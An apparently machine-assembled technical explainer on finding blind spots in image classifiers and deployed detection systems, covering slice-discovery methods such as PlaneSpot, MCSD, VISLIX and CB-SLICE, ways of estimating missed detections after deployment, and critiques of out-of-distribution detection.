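A tiny cluster can have a very high error rate, so one common rule ranks clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. The 200 pedestrians at night score 0.4 × 80 = 32, a cluster of 2,000 images with 120 errors scores 0.06 × 120 = 7.2, and five unrelated images that the model got wrong score 1 × 5 = 5.

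### Chance findings

The last step is necessary because a search through enough groups will find bad ones even if the model has no blind spots. Suppose a model makes errors at random on 5% of 10,000 images, and someone divides the images into 1,000 groups of ten. The chance that a group contains four or more errors is about 0.1%, so on average one of the 1,000 groups will have an accuracy of 60% or less. In a group of 200, an accuracy that low would require 80 or more errors, and the chance of that is practically zero.

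Real algorithms consider far more than 1,000 groupings, and they choose the boundaries to enclose errors. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A search could return just the 10% that it got wrong. These pictures all show zebras with people, and the model's accuracy on them is 0%, so a reader would conclude that it always fails on zebras with people.

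### Scoring the methods with planted blind spots

Nobody knows all the blind spots of an ordinary model, so it is hard to say how many a search has missed. Plumb and colleagues dealt with this by training models with blind spots they had chosen.

Their benchmark, SpotCheck, generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in size, colour, texture and background. The model must detect whether a picture contains a square. To create a blind spot, such as pictures with both a square and a circle, the researchers gave every training picture of that kind the wrong label but kept all the test labels correct. They checked that each model correctly classified 99% of the pictures outside its blind spots and almost none inside them, which ruled out other large blind spots.

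They made 100 combinations of data and model, each with one to three blind spots, and let each search method return up to ten groups of pictures. A group counted as belonging to a blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures came from that blind spot. A method counted as finding a blind spot if the groups belonging to that blind spot together covered at least 80% of it.

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, works on one class at a time:

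1. It takes the embedding from the model's last hidden layer and compresses it to two numbers, so that each picture becomes a point on a plane.
2. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third number, multiplied by a weight that sets how much confidence counts.
3. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the points and chooses the number of clusters with a standard statistical criterion.
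4. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

The researchers compressed the embedding because clustering is generally easier with fewer dimensions. They compared PlaneSpot with three earlier methods, Barlow, Spotlight and Domino. They repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large public collection. In that test, the model had to detect animals, and the planted blind spots were groups such as zebras, or elephants with people.

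| Method | Blind spots found, synthetic pictures | Returned groups that were false, synthetic pictures | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

On photographs, even the best method missed more than half of the planted blind spots, although the researchers had lowered both 80% requirements to 50%. The rates of false groups also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out every case in which a method found no blind spots. There is no such rate for photographs, because a group that matches no planted blind spot may be a natural blind spot.

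All the methods did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two of them into one group. Most also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots, which contain fewer pictures. On the synthetic pictures, every method was less likely to find a blind spot that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture.

Two settings of Spotlight performed almost identically on average but differed clearly in whether they found broad or narrow blind spots. A reviewer with a real model has no known blind spots to tune Spotlight against, so it makes sense to run the search with several settings. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blind spots created with wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally.

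### Manifold compactness

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, wanted a measure of whether the members of a slice belong together that did not depend on somebody having labelled the slices. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, then count how many links stay inside the slice:

compactness = (number of links between members) / (number of members)

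A slice of near neighbours scores higher than a scattered set of errors. The name comes from the idea that images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible embeddings, so a chain of neighbours measures similarity better than a straight line does.

Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

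Here lᵢ is the model's loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 if not. The first sum is larger when the slice contains examples that the model gets badly wrong, and the second is larger when it contains examples that are neighbours of each other. The user sets λ, which balances the two sums, and limits the share of the data that the slice may contain. To find a second slice, the user removes the first and runs the algorithm again.

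Yu and colleagues tested it on dcbench, a public benchmark with 886 combinations of data, model and known weak slices. The table shows, for each method, the share of its ten highest-ranked images that came from the known slice.

| Method | Slices from a misleading correlation | Rare slices | Slices with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
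| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

PlaneSpot, which won the earlier comparison, came last in this one. The two tests used different data and different measures. Plumb and colleagues required a method to cover most of a blind spot, while dcbench checks only the top ten images. Each group of researchers also found that its own method was best, so neither ranking is a reliable basis for choosing a single method.

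MCSD also scored highest on compactness, but that is weak evidence because the algorithm maximises compactness directly.

The researchers then ran MCSD on models without planted slices:

- A model that recognised blond hair in celebrity photographs was right about 76% of blond people, but only 34% of those in the slice. The sampled pictures from the slice all showed men.
- A pedestrian detector for cars had an average precision of 71% overall and 54% in the slice, where the sampled scenes were all at night.
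- A model that flagged toxic comments caught 61% of them overall and 25% in the slice. Most of the comments in the slice were positive about minority groups.
- A model that looked for illness in chest X-rays recognised 46% of ill patients overall and 32% in the slice, where the sampled X-rays were all frontal views.

The X-ray result shows why the description needs a separate test. The 32% figure covers only the images the algorithm selected, not all frontal X-rays of ill patients. If the model does equally well on frontal and side views in general, "frontal" describes the slice but doesn't explain the errors.

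### Searching the mistakes of an object detector

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds. In one street scene, it can find one car, miss another and mistake a bin for a car. An embedding of the whole picture mixes all three. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that embeds each box separately, together with a region around it twice as large. The surroundings often matter. In one picture, the detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

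VISLIX clusters a detector's misses and false alarms, then adds nearby correct detections to estimate how often the detector fails in each cluster. A vision-language model answers questions about each mistake, and a language model summarises the answers in a description. Users can also draw a region on a map of the mistakes or search for a phrase.

Six engineers new to VISLIX tried it on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. For the car detector, which made 395 mistakes, VISLIX returned 13 slices. One consisted mainly of mistakes at airports and another involved motorcycles. An older tool that searches a fixed list of visual concepts produced three distinct slices for the same detector, all of which VISLIX had also found. Nobody had planted any slices, so the number VISLIX missed is unknown, but it missed at least one. On the map of the person detector's mistakes, an engineer noticed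 a dense patch that the algorithm had not reported, which contained many pictures of people with horses.

Another engineer suspected that snow was a problem and searched for cars in snowy weather. The resulting slice had five false alarms and eight misses. The tool calculated that the detector had found 27% of the cars, which implies only three correct detections. The engineer had chosen the mistakes by their descriptions, but the tool added correct detections only if their embeddings were close to a mistake. The count may therefore leave out cars in snow that the detector found easily. The slice is a good reason to collect more pictures of snow, but the 27% is a poor estimate of the share of cars the detector finds in snow.

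VISLIX's written explanations were sometimes wrong. The explanation for one slice was that the dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that these objects had hidden part of the dog. Some slices also contained labelling errors, including cars that the detector had found but the person labelling the picture had missed.

### Grouping errors by named concepts

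*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) explains groups of failures without relying on a second model's guess. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first estimate named properties, such as "medium size" or "lake in the background", and then choose a label from those estimates alone.

The method finds the properties that most affect the label when changed, and clusters the model's errors by the model's estimates of those properties. It describes each cluster by the properties that most determine which errors belong to it, and reports whether the model estimated them correctly. A developer can then see whether the model misjudged a property or estimated it correctly but still gave the wrong label. In one test, a model that added two handwritten digits often mistook a 3 on the right for a 2, so it needed more varied examples of the digit 3. In another, a model that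 labelled faces as male or female correctly recognised that some men had blond hair but still labelled them female, because its training data included few blond men.

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on four collections with known weak slices. The table shows the results of CB-SLICE and Domino, the strongest competitor on most of the collections, for one way of training the models. The measure is again the share of top-ten images that came from the known slice.

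| Data | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) | 62% | 83% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 64% | 84% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 86% | 91% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 41% | 100% |

CB-SLICE had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave its models labels for the properties that defined many of the known slices, including the bird's background and the red colour of some digits. A reviewer who does not already suspect the background may not have labelled it.

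CB-SLICE also analyses only errors, so every group it returns has an accuracy of 0%. To get an error rate, the reviewer has to add the correctly classified images with the same properties. For example, one known slice was land birds on water, but a model classified about 80% of them correctly. One of CB-SLICE's groups suggested that size was another cause of the errors. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, and the model mistook some land birds for medium-sized ones.

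### Searching with output probabilities only

A buyer of a recognition service may have neither the network nor its training data. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, search for a classifier's habits with generated images instead:

1. A language model writes a short description, such as "a picture of a bird".
2. An image generator draws it.
3. The classifier returns its probability for the class under study.
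4. The language model revises the description to raise that probability, and the loop repeats up to 1,000 times.

The words and details that keep producing high probabilities show what the classifier responds to. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, they included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for land birds. A standard ImageNet classifier often predicted "snorkel" for pictures that showed only waves or sea animals.

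To test whether such words identified real slices, the researchers used them to sort the training images into groups, then retrained a classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.6% for Waterbirds and 90.0% for CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% after ordinary training. The same kind of retraining with the true group labels reached 89.9% and 90.0%. The words were evidently good enough to sort the images, but the result is only an indirect test of the search because this step used the training images, which a buyer would not have.

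UNBOX finds cues but does not measure error rates, so a buyer who learns that the classifier responds to water still has to test it on pictures of waterbirds away from water. The search also works badly for cues that are hard to put into words. It failed on howler monkeys, which the training pictures often showed against dense leaves with subtle textures. Each step took about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full run of 1,000 steps takes about four hours per class.

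### What a search cannot separate

A search that relies on an embedding cannot separate images that the embedding represents in nearly the same way. Suppose a model misses 80 of 200 pedestrians who face away from the camera (40%) and 40 of 800 other pedestrians (5%), and a reviewer searches with an embedding that barely encodes which way people face. However the software divides the 1,000 pedestrians, each cluster will contain roughly the same mixture of the two groups and have an error rate of about 12%.

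If the software also uses the errors, it can gather the 120 missed people into one group. A person looking at the pictures might notice that two thirds of these people face away, compared with a fifth of all pedestrians. An automatic description based on the same embedding would not include this detail.

Using the model's own last embedding avoids part of this problem. If two pictures have exactly the same embedding, the model gives both the same answer, so if they also have the same correct label, it is right about both or wrong about both. Grouping them therefore cannot hide a difference in error rate, but it can hide the reason for the errors. A model that misses both people on crutches and people under umbrellas might represent them alike, and the search would then return one mixed group that no short description fits.

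One answer is to repeat the search with a different embedding. Domino, which uses CLIP, found fewer blind spots than Spotlight in the synthetic pictures but more in the photographs. After further tests, Plumb and colleagues attributed part of the difference to CLIP, which they suggest suits ordinary photographs because it was trained on similar ones. Another option is to use an earlier layer of the model, which may preserve details that the last layer drops.

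Human-written tags are another solution, because searching them does not depend on an embedding. If someone records which way each pedestrian faces, a simple table shows the error rate for each direction. Tags such as the time of day or camera number take no extra work, but others take many hours, and people only write tags for properties they expect to matter.

### Missing labels and missing kinds of input

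The search needs correct labels to identify errors. If a rare slice makes up 0.1% of the input, a reviewer has to label about 50,000 randomly sampled images to get about 50 from the slice. The reviewer can reduce the work by labelling only the cases in which the model had low confidence or two models disagreed, but this misses errors that both models make confidently. Generated images come with an intended label from the request, such as "a pedestrian in snow", but someone still has to check that the image matches it.

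No search can find failures on kinds of input that are missing from the data. If no test image shows a person pushing a bicycle across a road, no cluster will show that the model fails on such people. The reviewer has to add the missing cases by staging them, collecting them elsewhere, or generating or editing images.

Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, shows that editing images can reveal a group of failures. The models correctly classified 92.0% of waterbirds photographed on water. When Mansouri cut out the birds and pasted them onto other backgrounds, accuracy was 93.2% on water, so the editing itself did little harm, but only 40.6% on land. A search for errors in a collection where every waterbird was on water would probably have missed this group.

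Mansouri chose the group from four predefined ones and did not run an ordinary error search on it, so this does not show that slice discovery failed. Such a search might have found the weakness, because the Waterbirds dataset contains some waterbirds on land.

Another experiment in the same preprint did search for hidden slices, but it looked for groups of images in which the model's output carried little information about the bird after the effect of the background was removed. It found a slice on which the model was 98.8% accurate. Mansouri did not test whether changing the background would cause errors there, so we don't know whether the slice is a blind spot. The search used a land-to-water direction in CLIP's embedding, but a random direction produced a slice with similarly little information. The low information may therefore reflect the model's high confidence on those images rather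 than anything about backgrounds.

### Telling a real slice from an artefact

A cluster with a high error rate may reflect chance, wrong labels or a mistaken description. The following checks separate these from a real slice:

1. Write the description down before looking at new examples, in words precise enough for a stranger to apply. "Pedestrians at night, no street lighting" is better than "dark scenes".
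2. Collect fresh examples that fit the description, including ones the model gets right. The people who choose them should not see the model's answers. Plumb and colleagues propose much the same test for comparing search methods.
3. Have someone check the labels of these examples, also without seeing the model's answers. If the errors disappear, the slice was a labelling fault.
4. Compare the slice with similar examples that lack the property, such as pedestrians of the same size in daylight. If the error rates match, size may be the real cause.
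5. Where possible, change only the property and see whether the answer changes, as Mansouri did with the backgrounds.

The more candidate slices a reviewer tests, the more evidence each one needs. Suppose a reviewer tests 20 candidates on 50 fresh images each, and the model's normal error rate is 5%. To keep the chance of even one false confirmation below 5%, the reviewer needs a threshold that a slice with the normal error rate would reach less than 0.25% of the time (5% divided by 20). That threshold is nine errors in 50 images, when two or three would be normal. A slice with 60% accuracy would produce about 20 errors and almost certainly reach the threshold. A slice with 85% accuracy would reach it only about a third of the time, so falling short doesn't prove that a candidate is harmless.

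### Retesting after retraining

Developers often respond to a confirmed slice by adding similar examples to the training data. They then need to test the model on a fresh set of examples from the slice, because the first set guided the repair and the model may have memorized some of those images.

They also have to test everything else. Plumb and colleagues cite work showing that repairs aimed at one blind spot often make others worse. In the example of 10,000 images, retraining might cut the errors on pedestrians at night from 80 to 20 but raise the errors elsewhere from 420 to 480. Overall accuracy would still be 95%, so the developers would see the change only in the separate figures. They should measure every slice found earlier and run the search again, since the new errors may form a new group.

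A fair comparison also needs a model that received the same amount of extra training without the added examples. Yan and colleagues included one when they retrained the VISLIX person detector with images resembling eight of its slices. The detector's average precision rose from 75.4% to between 78% and 79%, while extra training on the original data lowered it to 72.7%. So the improvement probably came from the choice of images. But the researchers had only a training set and a validation set. They found the slices in the validation set and apparently measured the improvement there too, which may have exaggerated it.

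Developers should retest the failure itself, because a related measure can improve while the failure remains. Mansouri trained models to carry more information about the bird that did not depend on the background, and the measure of that information rose from 0.289 to 0.330. Accuracy on the selected waterbirds still fell by 52.9 percentage points when the background changed from water to land, compared with 52.6 points for models trained normally.

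## Finding misses after a system is deployed

Slice discovery needs examples with known answers. A system in daily use produces few of them, because staff check its alarms but the log doesn't record its misses.

Some misses come to light anyway. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) give the example of credit-card fraud, which customers eventually report. Their contrasting example is a company that tries to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If its software classifies a hateful page as harmless, the company usually never finds out.

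The log can even look better while the system gets worse. Raising the parcel depot's threshold from 2 to 3 makes a larger share of the scanner's alarms true, but it then finds far fewer batteries. A manager who saw only the alarms would think the scanner had improved.

### Sampling below the threshold

The simplest remedy is to check some of the cases that the system did not report. Attenberg and colleagues show why this can take a lot of work. Suppose that one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and that the software classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless pages correctly. A random sample of 20,000 pages contains about 20 hateful ones, and the software misses one of them. In general,

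pages to inspect per miss ≈ 1/(p × m)

where p is the share of pages that are hateful and m is the miss rate. Here that is 1/(0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000. Leaving out the pages that the software flagged saves only about 5% of the work.

One miss is not enough to estimate a rate. A reviewer would have to check about 200,000 pages to find ten, and a count of ten is still compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 misses per 200,000 pages.

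Staff can find misses faster by concentrating on cases just below the threshold. At threshold 2, the depot's scanner misses about 1.9 batteries a day, most of which score between 1 and 2.

| Score | Parcels a day | Missed batteries a day | Parcels to open per battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1,360 | 1.56 | 870 |
| Below 1 | 8,405 | 0.36 | 23,000 |

Suppose staff open one parcel in ten from the upper band and one in 100 from the lower. They would open about 220 parcels a day, which takes seven hours at two minutes each. To estimate the total number of misses, they multiply the batteries they find in the upper band by 10 and those in the lower band by 100. In a typical month they would find five in the upper band and none in the lower, so they would estimate 50 misses, when the true average is 58. But a single battery from the lower band would add 100 to the estimate, so the depot should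 combine several months of results before relying on it.

Most cases from a feature-level blind spot would be in the lower band. If a new type of battery scored exactly like harmless parcels, 84% of these batteries would score below 1. Staff who opened only parcels from the upper band would find few of them and could not tell how many they had missed.

### Inserting test items during operation

Airports test X-ray screening while it is in use. Software projects a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that it was a test. Airports can measure the miss rate this way without searching for missed items, because they already know which images contain an added weapon.

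Operators can test a deployed automatic system with recordings or real objects that it should recognize. The test can reveal misses caused by changes since the pre-deployment trial, such as a new threshold, a dirty lens or a camera knocked out of position. A recording tests only the stages after the point where it enters the system. A video clip fed into the software won't reveal a dirty lens, so someone has to walk in front of the camera to test for that.

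Pasted pictures can also make a system look better than it is, because the software may react to the pasted edges rather than the object. Testers can check for this by pasting in harmless objects the same way and seeing whether they also raise alarms.

Tests that trigger a real response can be dangerous, because even a cancelled alert can bring the police, as happened at Kenwood High School. A school that tests its system by inserting pictures of guns has to tell everyone who might call the police that a test is running, or stop test alerts before they leave the monitoring room.

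Inserted items, like cases planted before deployment, test only for what somebody thought to include, so an airport that projects only metal knives does not learn whether its screening misses ceramic ones.

### Keeping the raw data

When an incident reveals a miss, investigators need the input that the system received. An FAA analyst could trace the gyrocopter's flight to the Capitol because unfiltered radar recordings still existed. Many camera systems save video only when they detect something, so they keep no footage of what they miss.

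Storing the recordings is often affordable. A camera that produces 4 megabits a second fills about 43 gigabytes a day, or 1.3 terabytes in 30 days. How long to keep the recordings depends on how long it takes to discover an incident. A museum notices a missing painting the next morning, but a shop may discover thefts only when it counts its stock months later. If privacy law or cost rules out keeping everything, the operator can keep full recordings for a random sample of hours and only the scores for the rest.

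The operator should also record the software version and the settings. Investigators can then rerun the input to find out which kind of blind spot caused the miss. They can also search older recordings for similar cases, which may reveal earlier misses that nobody noticed.

### Comparing with a second source

Suppose a nature reserve uses cameras and software to report people who enter at night, and rangers also patrol on foot. In one year the cameras report 80 entries and the patrols find 50, of which 40 are on both lists. The cameras therefore caught 40 of the 50 entries that the patrols found, or 80%. If they caught the same share of all entries, their 80 reports are 80% of the total:

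total ≈ 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

So the cameras missed about 20 entries. The patrols found ten of those, and both missed about ten. Ecologists use this method to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many of the animals they catch next time are marked.

Even if the assumptions hold, the estimate could be off by chance, and the true total could be anywhere from about 90 to 110. It cannot be lower than 90, because the two lists together contain 90 different entries.

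The main assumption is that patrols were equally likely to find an entry whether or not the cameras caught it. Suppose another 50 people entered through a ravine that has no cameras and that rangers never visit. The counts stay at 80, 50 and 40, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150. The cameras missed 70 entries, or 47%, while the estimate puts the miss rate at 20%.

The estimate is also too low if some entries are merely harder for both the cameras and the patrols to catch. Suppose there are 100 entries on clear nights, when the cameras catch 80% and the patrols catch 50%, and 100 in fog, when the cameras catch 10% and the patrols catch 5%. On average, the cameras then catch 90 entries, the patrols catch 55, and 40.5 are on both lists. The estimate is about 122, although the true total is 200.

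Sending rangers wherever a camera raises an alarm also makes the estimate too low, because it adds the same entries to both lists. Sending them only where there are no cameras makes it too high. Poor record-keeping also makes it too high. If the reserve fails to match ten of the 40 shared entries, the estimate rises to 133.

A second source is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. A pressure sensor under a path works in fog, so it would be a better check on the cameras than a second set of cameras. The reserve should also make separate estimates for clear and foggy nights, although the estimate for foggy nights would be very rough because it would rest on only five patrol finds.

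### Paying people to find confident errors

Companies often have a person review the cases that a model is unsure about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that cannot decide whether a photograph shows a cat. Nobody reviews the cases the model is certain about, even when it is wrong. Researchers call these confident errors "unknown unknowns".

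Attenberg and colleagues paid people to look for them. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, submitted web pages that they thought the software would misclassify. Trusted reviewers then decided what each page really contained. The researchers had to change the design several times:

- At first they paid one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the software got wrong. Workers had to wait from a few minutes to a few hours for the reviewers, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well.
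- The researchers then showed workers the software's answer immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the software had flagged, which were much easier to find than missed hate speech. Some submitted random pages and claimed that the correct answers were wrong.
- Splitting the job in two solved much of this, because workers now had to look for one type of error at a time and the software could reject unsuitable pages.
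- Finally, the researchers made the bonus proportional to the software's confidence in its wrong answer.

For comparison, student interns did the usual check, inspecting an equal number of pages from each range of confidence scores. The table shows the share of pages that turned out to be errors for the hate speech program and for a second program that detected adult content.

| Program | Usual check | Pages from paid workers |
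|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |

The comparison favors the paid workers, because they could see the software's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. Their figures leave out the pages they looked at and rejected, whereas the interns' figures include every page inspected. The kinds of error found are more informative than these figures. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the software had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while most of the errors found by the usual check were borderline cases.

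The cases the workers found also had properties in common, since a new model trained on some of them classified the others fairly well. That model did poorly on the errors from the usual check, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' cases, which suggests that the two methods found different weaknesses.

Later projects also paid people to find errors. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that rewarded people for finding photographs that image models misclassified. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that gives workers more guidance. It derives simple rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions, then challenges workers to find cases that contradict them.

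None of these methods measures the miss rate, because people choose what to submit. A company can use them to discover that its software misses some kind of hate speech, but it then has to sample pages to learn how common that kind is.

### Choosing which confident predictions to check

An operator who can check only some of many unlabelled cases can let software choose which ones. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. The model can separate dogs from cats in its training data by colour alone, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

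Their method has two steps. It first divides the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then decides, one case at a time, which group a person should check next. It picks the group with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n)

The reward is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, minus a charge for labelling. T is the number of checks so far across all groups, and n is the number in this group. The second term favours groups that people have rarely checked.

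Suppose ten checks in one group have found three errors, and two checks in another have found none. If we ignore the labelling charge, the first group scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 and the second scores 0 + 1.6 = 1.6. The next check goes to the second group, since two correct predictions are too little evidence to stop checking it. The full method also gives less weight to older results as a group runs out of unchecked cases.

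Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. For the Amazon reviews, they trained the model on electronics and tested it on books. For the other three collections, they created the blind spots by removing certain kinds of example from the training data. People could check 20% of the confident predictions.

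On all four collections, the method collected more reward than checking cases at random, those where the model was least confident, or those most unlike the training data. In the photographs, it repeatedly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were absent from the training data, and checked white cats less often.

The threshold for a "confident" prediction was only 0.65, so some of these errors were less extreme than those the paid workers found. Like slice discovery, the method works only when errors form groups that the available features can describe. Otherwise it does no better than random checking.

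### When different situations look the same to the system

Sometimes a system cannot distinguish between situations that require different actions. For example, engineers might train a self-driving car in a simulator that contains no ambulances. On a real road, the car cannot tell an ambulance from any other large vehicle, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) calls a situation a blind spot if the system's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the system.

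This is another case of f(x) = f(x′), and more driving in the same simulator will not solve it. The researchers instead use human feedback to predict where the car should ask for help.

Feedback on a deployed system's actions can appear contradictory. MIT's *Identifying Artificial Intelligence 'Blind Spots'* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that acted correctly nine times out of ten in what looked like the same situation. A majority vote would label the situation safe, although the tenth case involved an ambulance. If a person has judged the car's own action, one "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot, but nine "acceptable" labels do not rule one out.

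Feedback from demonstrations is harder to interpret, because if a human driver changes lanes where the car would have stayed, both actions may have been fine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore use the established Dawid-Skene algorithm to estimate how common blind spots are and how often each kind of label is wrong. The algorithm revises both estimates in turn until they stop changing. A second program then learns which features the blind spots share, so that it can predict blind spots in situations where nobody has given feedback. These predictions work only if blind spots are related to something the car can perceive, such as a vehicle's size.

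The researchers tested the method on two simple computer games, with a program standing in for the human. In one, a bird has to fly between pipes. Some pipes are copper, and flying high near them is dangerous, but the bird cannot perceive what a pipe is made of. The table shows the average reward with a lenient supervisor, who objected only to serious mistakes.

| When the bird asked for help | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asked |
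|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Predicted from corrections of its own flying | −125 | 14% |
| Predicted from demonstrations, counting every difference as a warning | −186 | 23% |
| Predicted from demonstrations, after a review of the differences | −373 | 5% |

Corrections closed a little over half of the performance gap between never asking for help and always asking, although the bird asked on only one decision in seven. Reviewed demonstrations led to worse performance than never asking. The expert flew low early enough to avoid the dangerous situations that the bird got into, so the demonstrations didn't include them. The review then marked the early differences between the bird's actions and the expert's as harmless, and the bird flew on without asking for help.

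To learn about misses, an operator should watch the system at work and correct its mistakes, because an expert doing the same task may never encounter the situations that cause them. This is harder with a car than with a game, since the operator has to intervene before a mistake does damage.

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors (2021)* tries to infer from an agent's behaviour which feature the agent is missing. Its method identified colour as the problem for a simulated agent that could not tell red from green. When 30% of the agent's actions were random, a version of the method that did not account for randomness also reported blind spots that did not exist.

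Even if the car predicted its blind spots perfectly, it could not tell an ambulance from other large vehicles, so it could only ask for help near all of them. If one large vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, the car would ask 1,000 times to get one ambulance right. Its engineers would do better to add a feature for flashing lights or sirens.

### Can a system flag unfamiliar inputs itself?

Out-of-distribution detection could let a system flag unfamiliar inputs for review without any human feedback. The many methods for it usually take a trained classifier, compute a second score for how unfamiliar an input is, and flag inputs that score above a threshold.

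Studies usually measure success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

One simple method uses the scores, or logits, that a classifier computes for each class before it picks a label. The logit for class k is

Σ wₖⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is how strongly the network's feature j responds to the picture, and wₖⱼ is how much that feature counts for or against class k. If even the highest logit is low, the method flags the picture as unfamiliar.

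In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that low logits can reveal unfamiliar objects mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network detects new ones. A network trained on cars and trucks has features for wheels and windscreens but none for long necks. When it receives a picture of a giraffe, few of its features respond, so every logit is low.

Several experiments support this. In one, pictures of familiar objects strongly activated about ten features on average, and pictures of new objects only about six. In another, researchers blurred familiar objects in pictures to see which features depended on them. Across 857 pictures of new objects, almost all the variation in the unfamiliarity score came from features that normally respond to familiar objects and count in favour of a class.

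The researchers also tested two predictions of the hypothesis. Hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar, and blurring the objects reduced AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. Training on additional classes should help, because the network then learns more features. Adding 80 classes to a network's original ten raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

A third prediction was that the highest logit would do better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features are from the average for the nearest class. It did better on all five tests, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 for the distance. This result is weaker support than it seemed in 2022, because newer versions of the distance method do well on some large tests.

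If the hypothesis is right, a system of this kind will often miss a new object next to a familiar one. For example, a child beside a forklift does not weaken the forklift's features, so the highest logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object and then scoring it separately, but the program that locates objects must then find things it was never trained on.

New objects that resemble familiar ones are also difficult. The more a new category resembles a known one, the more confidently a classifier tends to confuse them, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". The ambulance, for example, has all the familiar features of a large vehicle.

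### The 2025 critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that adjusting the scores cannot fix this. Distance methods measure how unusual an input's features are, and methods that use logits measure how uncertain the model's choice of label is. Either measure can be a poor guide to what the operator wants to know, which is whether the input is of a kind that the training data did not include.

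A model can be unsure about a picture of familiar classes, for example if it shows two objects that each have their own class. In tests, the usual methods separated such pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A model can also be confident about a picture of a new class. In one experiment, a small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

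In tests of 14 larger models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, methods based on logits also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. At those rates, a warehouse camera that sees 10,000 familiar objects and ten unfamiliar ones a day would raise about 500 false flags and catch fewer than four of the unfamiliar objects.

Li and colleagues estimated how much any method could achieve by training a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, using only the model's last-layer features. They treat the remaining errors as irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because their classifier could only draw a straight boundary and did not use earlier layers, which may contain more detail. But the task is harder for a detector that wasn't trained on the unfamiliar pictures.

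They then tried the usual remedies.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the model to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar pictures | Detected most new classes better, but accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes fell by more than 10% |
| Add a class for "anything else" | After training with cups and skyscrapers in that class, it worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice |
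| Estimate how uncertain the model is about its own parameters | Detection got worse as the amount of training data grew |
| Use larger models and more data | Better, but the largest model still had more than 5% error that the researchers counted as irreducible |

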